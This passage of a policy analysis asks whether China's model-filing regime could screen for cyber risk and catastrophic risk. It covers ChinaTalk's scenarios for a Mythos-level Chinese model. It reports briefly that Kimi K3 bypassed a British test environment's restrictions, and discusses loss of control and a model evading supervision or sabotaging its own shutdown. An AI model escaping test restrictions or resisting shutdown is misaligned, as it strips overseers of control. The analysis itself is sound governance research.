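Even if the CAC had good tests and skilled testers, its officials would have to be willing to delay a product that Chinese companies, customers and other ministries want. They seem most likely to do so over the risk of cyberattacks, which threaten the state's own networks. It is much less clear that they would delay a model over biological risks or loss of control.

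### Reasons to act

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the CAC's own journal that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. According to CNA, he said they could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

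China has reason to feel vulnerable to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Chinese state-owned companies had no such help, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk describes their cybersecurity as notoriously poor. Anyone who downloaded a Chinese model with the same abilities could use it against these companies.

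Senior officials have also talked for years about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi Jinping also raised the issue in his July speech. MIRI, an American group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, chose these statements to show that China would cooperate, and many of them come from speeches to foreign audiences. The statements are weak evidence of what a provincial internet office would do with a filing.

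The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. These are better evidence because they address Chinese developers. CNA reports that they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. These duties concern how developers supervise agents and do not determine whether a model may launch.

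China's reputation abroad gives the authorities a further reason to act. Ma reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese government wants to lead such a body, and Chinese companies supply models to much of the world, so a disaster caused by one of those models would embarrass the government. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already bypassed the restrictions of a British test environment. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk predicts that the real public relations crisis will come when a cyberattack shuts down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a partner country.

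### Reasons to hold back

Many Chinese policymakers use "AI safety" to mean more ordinary problems than catastrophic risk. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reported in May 2026 that the Chinese side still concentrated on existing, practical issues. These included American chip restrictions, filing requirements, content compliance, AI companions and copyright in training data. The Americans mostly wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and agents that might escape control.

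That account predates Xi's speech and Chen's article, so it may understate current concern. But officials also face little public pressure to hold a model back. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk says the idea of AI as a catastrophic risk has not taken hold in China, where people mostly worry about jobs.

Economic growth gives the authorities a reason not to use filing this way. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that China put AI development and growth ahead of frontier safety in both domestic and international policy. Long evaluations also cost developers money, because they have only a short time to earn from a model before a better one replaces it.

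Competition with the United States makes Beijing more suspicious of warnings about AI. It has dismissed some as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. However, officials can reject foreign demands and still impose their own checks. Ma's Global Times article accuses Anthropic's chief executive of using safety as a weapon, but praises Chinese companies for restricting their strongest models. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, once expected China to treat AI safety as a Western plot but now says that this "has definitely not happened".

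Officials' willingness to delay a model may depend more on how far behind they feel China is. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the Chinese government cracked down on technology companies when it was confident, gave them more freedom after ChatGPT made it feel insecure, and has regained confidence since DeepSeek's success. If he is right, officials would be least willing to delay a Chinese model when American models were pulling ahead.

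Open weights also have diplomatic value. Since 2023 China has presented itself as the country that shares AI while the United States hoards it. Sheehan doubts that Beijing would give up this image to impose broad controls, and expects any restriction to let it claim that it was only running some checks before sharing. The companies also want to keep releasing open weights. According to 凤凰网, DeepSeek restated its commitment to them in the same December policy that set conditions on their release.

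Finally, no official wants to have approved a model that later crippled a power grid. Ottinger thinks this fear would turn an order to evaluate models before release into "endless evaluation". Until such an order exists, the same fear gives agencies a reason to avoid the job, since nobody can blame an agency for failing at a duty it never had. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* also treats who is responsible for AI safety in China as an open question, with the CAC, the state planning agency and some new body as candidates.

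### Adding cyber tests to filing

In July 2026, Sheehan and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, discussed with ChinaTalk how the CAC would respond to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Both said China was better prepared than the United States, where several agencies had spent months working out who was in charge. Chinese developers already know where to submit a model and what to send.

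Sheehan expects the CAC first to "bolt cyber-related tests" onto the existing ones. During a CAC campaign to clean up AI applications, MiniMax already had to add safeguards against generating malicious code. This is probably the best evidence that the CAC will act on a danger other than forbidden content, but the product was already on the market and the safeguard is fairly easy to add.

If a Chinese model suddenly reached the level of Mythos, Sheehan thinks the government would give access first to ministries and operators of critical infrastructure, then to large companies, and allow a wide release only after they had repaired their systems. Xu also expects a delay, but a less dramatic one, because a model that is good at finding flaws is equally good at helping to fix them. He is sure that in China a government agency would start an early-access programme and choose its members, whereas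 Anthropic did both for Glasswing.

Sheehan says that approvals were essentially licences in 2023, when companies held back models for three to six months, but have since become more like registration. The process is still a burden, but it is no longer "a hard no on model releases". To use filing to oversee catastrophic risks, the CAC would have to become willing to block releases again, as well as add tests.

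#### Why a surprise release is unlikely

The written tests do not cover cyber risk, so a developer could in theory complete its filing and publish a dangerous model without disclosing the model's dangerous capabilities. Sheehan calls this "very bold and self-destructive behavior". At least until a year or two ago, the CAC held weekly meetings with AI developers' policy staff, sometimes just to hear their views, and it once called them in to talk about the Hollywood writers' strike. A company that hid a major advance from a regulator it met every week could expect trouble with all its later products.

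Xu says that no Chinese company has released a model to the public without registering it or warning the regulator. Schneider objected that the ride-hailing company Didi went ahead with its share listing after officials told it not to. Xu replied that listing shares in New York differs from releasing a model. Didi's listing still shows that a large Chinese company can misjudge how much defiance officials will tolerate.

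Sheehan himself pointed out that companies do not file every new version, and that the register contains far fewer models from DeepSeek or Alibaba than the companies offer for download. A dangerous upgrade could therefore be released without being filed, even if no company defied the CAC.

### Plans to restrict foreign access

The clearest report of officials considering limits on the best models is about overseas access, not safety testing. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the commerce ministry met with leading AI companies, based on three unnamed people familiar with the meetings. Officials from the state planning agency also attended.

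Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence, and restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

Two sources also said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. That fear could equally justify testing Chinese models for the same abilities or keeping those models for China's own use. The commerce ministry's later draft of export controls is consistent with either response.

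Sheehan sees the talks mainly as an attempt to gain leverage. The commerce ministry does not test models and has had little part in AI regulation. Before the TikTok deal, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a veto over the sale. Adding model weights to the list would let the ministry block a future deal without knowing anything about a model's dangers.

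A proposal from a roundtable of legal experts in May comes closer to a safety gate. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, the participants suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. The most sensitive frontier models would not be released publicly or would be available only within China. The proposal has no official force, but its publication in a court journal suggests the idea is respectable in legal circles.

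### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

In July, four writers at ChinaTalk published three scenarios for how Beijing would handle the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In the scenarios, Z.ai has built the model and called it GLM 6.

In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes GLM 6's weights within hours of launch, as it has with earlier models. Within days, security specialists find that the model can discover unknown software flaws. Officials are worried by the cyberattacks on Chinese companies but pleased with the model's success abroad, and they let the release stand. They then add a check on cyber capabilities for every later model.

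In the second, Z.ai recognises the danger and takes the model to the CAC. Ministries and companies such as State Grid get access first and repair their systems. Approval takes a long time because nobody wants responsibility for it, and the public eventually gets a weakened version.

In the third scenario, the CAC extends its filing rules before GLM 6 arrives. Companies must report every major update, assess themselves for catastrophic cyber risk and give the state exclusive access for as long as it wants. The state keeps the full model and uses it to attack less prepared countries, while Z.ai sells a weakened version.

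| Author | Open release | Staged access led by the state | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

These figures are the personal judgements of four colleagues who had debated the question among themselves. The average is a convenient summary, but the reasons behind the figures are more useful.

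Schneider favours staged access because many parties would each gain a little from openness, while the harms would fall on the security apparatus, which has no interest in sharing hacking tools. He thinks full state control is unlikely because Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs alone.

Zakaria raised his estimate of the probability of open release after Kimi K3 came out without controversy. He puts the probability of secrecy at only 10 percent, because officials would first have to believe a developer's claim that its model was exceptional.

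Ottinger thinks the leadership would not withhold the model permanently, because it wants Chinese programmers to have the best tools. She also sees a conflict of interest that could favour open release, since everyone with the expertise to brief the government has a stake in the AI race.

Zhang puts secrecy first, pointing to official talk of preventing risks early and to China's history of hidden strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons programme. A model is also easier to hide than a factory, because satellite pictures of a data centre do not show what is running inside it.

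Events since July have not followed any of the scenarios exactly. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. The scores came from different testers, and the benchmark covers only one kind of hacking, but on this measure a Chinese developer had nearly reached the level ChinaTalk had imagined. Z.ai then delayed publishing the weights, publicly giving safety as its reason. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory doing this.

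MiniMax then restricted M4 in December. Both cases look like staged access led by companies, which Xu had thought unlikely in China. Unless officials privately asked for these precautions, the state has so far been less eager to take charge than three of the four forecasters expected.

### What else a stronger gate could be for

In ChinaTalk's third scenario, the world becomes more dangerous for everyone outside China even though the CAC does nearly everything an advocate of frontier testing might ask for. It makes companies report upgrades and assess catastrophic risks, and it examines models before the public can use them. Stronger pre-launch review could therefore do harm even if it worked as designed.

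#### Hacking tools for the state

A serious cyber test needs early access to a version of the model that does not refuse requests. An intelligence service would want the same version. In ChinaTalk's second scenario, the Ministry of State Security uses the period of exclusive access to search for software flaws it can exploit overseas. The scenario is fiction, but Ottinger notes that China has long had a system for collecting unknown flaws.

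Some influential people in China want such a model for more than defence. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave to the United States alone. Zhou sells security products to the government, so he has a commercial interest in alarming it.

The United States has the same problem. Sheehan assumes that American and Chinese intelligence agencies will each use the best models they can get against the other, whatever rules their governments adopt. The American scheme for voluntary early access gives federal agencies a similar opportunity.

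#### Censorship under a safety label

Chen's article listed six major risks from AI. The first was the threat to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", by which Chen meant that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. An official who followed that order of priorities would apply new testing powers to political content before cyberattacks.

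Companies already spend the vast majority of their compliance time on content, according to Sheehan. Access to a model's logs, repeated tests after each update and the power to order retraining would help officials censor models as much as it would help them check for biological risks. The CAC could also reject a model for its political answers and say the decision was about *anquan* (which means both "safety" and "security"), and nobody outside could contradict it.

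#### Results that nobody can check

Filing results are secret, so outsiders would not know whether a frontier test had been thorough. This would make the test less useful to other countries, which also face the danger from a Chinese model. Geopolitechs explains that an international check would be hard to arrange. Many in China would consider deep inspection of models by foreigners unacceptable, because it could serve as cover for collecting intelligence. But promises are difficult to verify without such inspection.

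Anthropic advocates placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this. According to CNA, China's standards do allow developers to commission outside assessments, and they include a role for outside researchers in testing and auditing open models.

### Can mixed motives still reduce risk?

A government can do something useful for mixed reasons. Sheehan compares AI safety with climate change. When he first went to China in 2008, a state newspaper described climate change as a Western plot to hold the country back. Chinese scientists later persuaded the government that the problem was real, and concern about air pollution and the chance to dominate green industries gave it further reasons to act. Sheehan concedes that AI safety may not offer comparable industries to dominate.

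Self-interest could work similarly here. Hengesbaugh argues in *Thought for the week* that China and the United States each have their own reasons to pursue stronger AI governance. A security ministry that wants a hacking tool for itself also wants to keep it from criminals and foreign rivals. Whatever its reasons, if the ministry stops a developer from publishing a model's weights, criminals cannot download them.

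How well this reply works depends on the risk. It is fairly convincing for biological misuse by terrorists, since the state gains nothing by letting them have a capable model. It also covers cyberattacks by criminals, but not those by the state, which could be the more dangerous attacker. Secrecy could increase the risk of losing control of a model, because a government that ran a powerful model inside its own networks, with few outsiders able to examine it, might be slow to discover that the model was evading supervision.

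Outsiders could learn something about the CAC's motives from which tests it added. Testing whether a model sabotages its own shutdown would not help spies or censors, so adding such a test would be good evidence of concern about safety. Giving CnAISDA a real role in domestic testing would also be encouraging. According to AI Frontiers, it would show that Chinese leaders had become more concerned about frontier risks. Exempting models that ministries use themselves would be a bad sign.

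How testers handle software flaws would be even more revealing. Testers who find an unknown flaw can report it to the software's maker or pass it to an intelligence agency. If, after a period of early access, they had reported many flaws to software makers, including foreign companies, the programme would be making everyone safer. If they had reported almost none while attacks abroad increased, the third scenario would look more plausible.

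For open-weight models, foreign testers could also check the CAC's work after release, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. They could compare how well accepted models resisted requests for help with weapons and how strictly those models avoided political subjects. If the models avoided politics but readily gave help with pathogens, the CAC's claim to be protecting the public from catastrophe would be hard to believe.
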